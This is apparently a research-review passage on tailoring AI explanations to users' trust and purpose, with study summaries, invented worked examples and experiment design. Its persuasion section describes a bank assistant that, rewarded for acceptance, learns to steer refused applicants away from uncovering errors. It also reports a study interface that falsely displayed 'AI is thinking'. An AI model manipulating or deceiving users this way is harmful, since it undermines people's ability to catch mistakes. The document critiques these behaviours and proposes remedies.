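Trust is harder to track than a trait because it changes as people use a system. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants answered 30 questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were doctors making diagnoses. When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

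Srinivasan and Thomason used this pattern to choose explanations. If trust was below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its answer, and if it was above 8, reasons why the answer might be wrong. They tested the idea with a simulated AI and then with a language model that helped 60 people with science questions. These are the results for the language model at moments of low or high trust:

| | Advice never adapted | Advice adapted to trust |
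|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct at these moments | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Unlike most work on adaptation, this study measured whether people relied on the right answers. The earlier tests also included groups who always saw the extra reasons. Always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate than giving none, so more explanation wasn't always better.

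The timing may still matter less than it appears. No group saw the reversed pattern, with supporting reasons at high trust and opposing ones at low trust, and no group saw the same number of explanations at random moments. Some of the benefit may also come from slowing people down. Users who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation at moments of high trust reduced reliance on wrong answers.

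The method is also difficult to use outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but no method achieved an F1 score above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust. A real system would therefore have to keep asking users how much they trust it. It would also need to know whether that trust was justified, since giving users reasons for doubt can do harm if the system is nearly always right. A loan reviewer who handles many cases could provide these ratings, but an applicant who is refused once has no history for the system to adapt to.

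### How to test whether adaptation helps

A fair test starts by crossing purposes with forms. Suppose researchers ask half their participants to decide whether to rely on a system's answers, and the other half to work out how to change an outcome. Within each half, they randomly assign people to contrastive or statistical explanations. For the first purpose, a correct judgement means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. For the second, it means recognising whether a proposed change would work. These invented results show the share of correct judgements:

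| Purpose | Contrastive | Statistical |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to rely | 62% | 70% |
| Change the outcome | 74% | 60% |
| Average | 68% | 65% |

If everyone gets the form that suits their purpose, the average is (70 + 74) ÷ 2 = 72%. The realistic alternative is to give everyone contrastive explanations, which averages 68%, so matching gains 4 percentage points. Matching gains 11 points over giving everyone the wrong form, which averages (62 + 60) ÷ 2 = 61%, but no designer would do that on purpose. If one form had been better for both purposes, matching would have had no advantage over giving everyone that form.

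Those 4 points also require the system to read every user's purpose correctly. If it is right for a share *a* of users, and equally often for both purposes, then:

Correct judgements = 72% × a + 61% × (1 − a) = 61% + 11% × a

Matching the form to the user breaks even with always using contrast when 61 + 11a = 68, where a is the share of cases the system gets right, so the system must be right about 64% of the time. MetaExplainer scored 59% for restating questions, and at that accuracy matching would yield 67.5%, slightly worse than the 68% from always using contrast. At the 51% it scored for choosing the type of explanation, matching would yield 66.6%.

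The break-even point is above 50% because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Compared with always using contrast, switching to statistics gains 8 points for a user who is deciding whether to rely, but loses 14 for one who wants to change the outcome. The system should therefore switch only when it is fairly sure that the user is in the first group. If it recognises just 20% of the first group but misreads only 2% of the second, it classifies 59% of users correctly overall, yet users make 68.7% of their judgements correctly, slightly more than if it always used contrast.

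Once the crossed experiment has shown that different purposes need different forms, a second one should test the whole system, including its mistakes about the user's purpose. It needs at least four groups: always contrastive, always statistical, adaptive, and random, with the same mix of forms as the adaptive group. The random group shows whether any benefit comes from tailoring or just from variety. The test has to be large, because detecting a rise from 68% to 72% with 80% probability takes about 2,050 judgements per group, and more if each person makes several.

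The closest published study is *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025). Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with directions from an agent that was wrong about 30% of the time. The agent explained its directions with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree, and after each explanation, participants said whether they wanted more of that kind. Participants made fewer mistakes when the agent chose the form by balancing these preferences against their performance than when it chose at random or followed preferences alone. The balanced approach did not do better than always giving a sentence, which was the best fixed form.

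| Study | Compared adaptation with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Random choice, preference alone and the best fixed form | Mistakes and preference |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | No extra reasons, and reasons every time | Reliance and accuracy |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Fixed questions and answers | Accuracy and understanding |
| Maruf and colleagues | No adaptive system, but different goals | Choices and ratings |
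| Chari and colleagues | Nothing | Ratings |
| Vineis and colleagues | The same system without checks (automatic tests only) | Perceived style and ratings |

None of these studies tests both contrastive and statistical explanations on users with different purposes and measures whether those users judge correctly. Broader research on reliance on AI has a similar gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of attempts to improve how people rely on AI, found mixed results and noted that studies often don't relate users' expertise or task difficulty to their measures of reliance.

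### When adaptation becomes persuasion

A system can also learn which form to use by trying different explanations and repeating those that get the best results. What it learns depends on what counts as a good result. Approval is the easiest to measure, but people can approve of an explanation that doesn't help them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer further questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong advice from the agent that adapted only to their preferences than from the one that also adapted to their performance.

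This could happen without anyone intending it. For example, a bank might refuse 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of errors in their files. Its assistant can explain a refusal either by listing the debts counted and giving the limit, or by saying that the system refuses most people with similar debts.

| | Debts and limit | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who accept the refusal | 930 | 970 |
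| Accepted refusals that are wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Disputes that uncover an error | 40 | 10 |
| Disputes that uncover no error | 30 | 20 |
| False trust | 1.1% | 4.1% |

If the assistant learns from how many people accept its answer, it will give the refusal rate (97% against 93%). It will have learned to stop applicants from finding the bank's mistakes while making only true statements.

The first remedy is to reward appropriate reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest a measure that weighs the harm of accepting wrong answers against that of rejecting right ones. If a missed error is five times as bad as a needless dispute, the first explanation gets a penalty of 10 × 5 + 30 = 80 and the second 40 × 5 + 20 = 220, so the assistant would choose the first. The bank would have to know which refusals were wrong. It could find out by having employees check a random sample of files, including those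 of people who didn't complain.

**Letting users switch form** limits the harm when the system misreads their purpose. Buttons such as "What would I have to change?" and "How often does this happen?" are enough. In the earlier example, suppose the system reads 59% of users correctly and half of the others switch to the form that suits them. Then 79.5% of users end up with the right form, and users make about 69.7% of judgements correctly, compared with 68% for the fixed form. The system should be careful about treating a switch as a lasting preference, because the form people like may not be the one they use best.

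The third remedy is to **keep the content fixed while the form varies**. Every refused applicant should get the decision, the main reason, the data behind it, the relevant limit and a way to request a review, regardless of what the assistant predicts she wants. The assistant can still change the order, vocabulary and amount of extra detail. PONTE's checks on numbers and factors are a practical start.

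Adapting explanations to a user's trust conflicts with this rule if the system shows supporting reasons to one person and opposing reasons to another. It would be safer to show both people both sets of reasons and change only the order. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system makes them. Yet in one of their own tests, the interface displayed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds when trust was low, although no extra reasoning took place. This message was deceptive whether or not it helped, and it did not improve people's decisions.

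A bank can check whether its assistant adapts only the form of its explanations by submitting the same file several times with different invented users: one angry, one trusting, one with a degree in finance. The explanations may differ in tone and order, but if only the angry user learns that she can ask for a review, the assistant is changing the content too.
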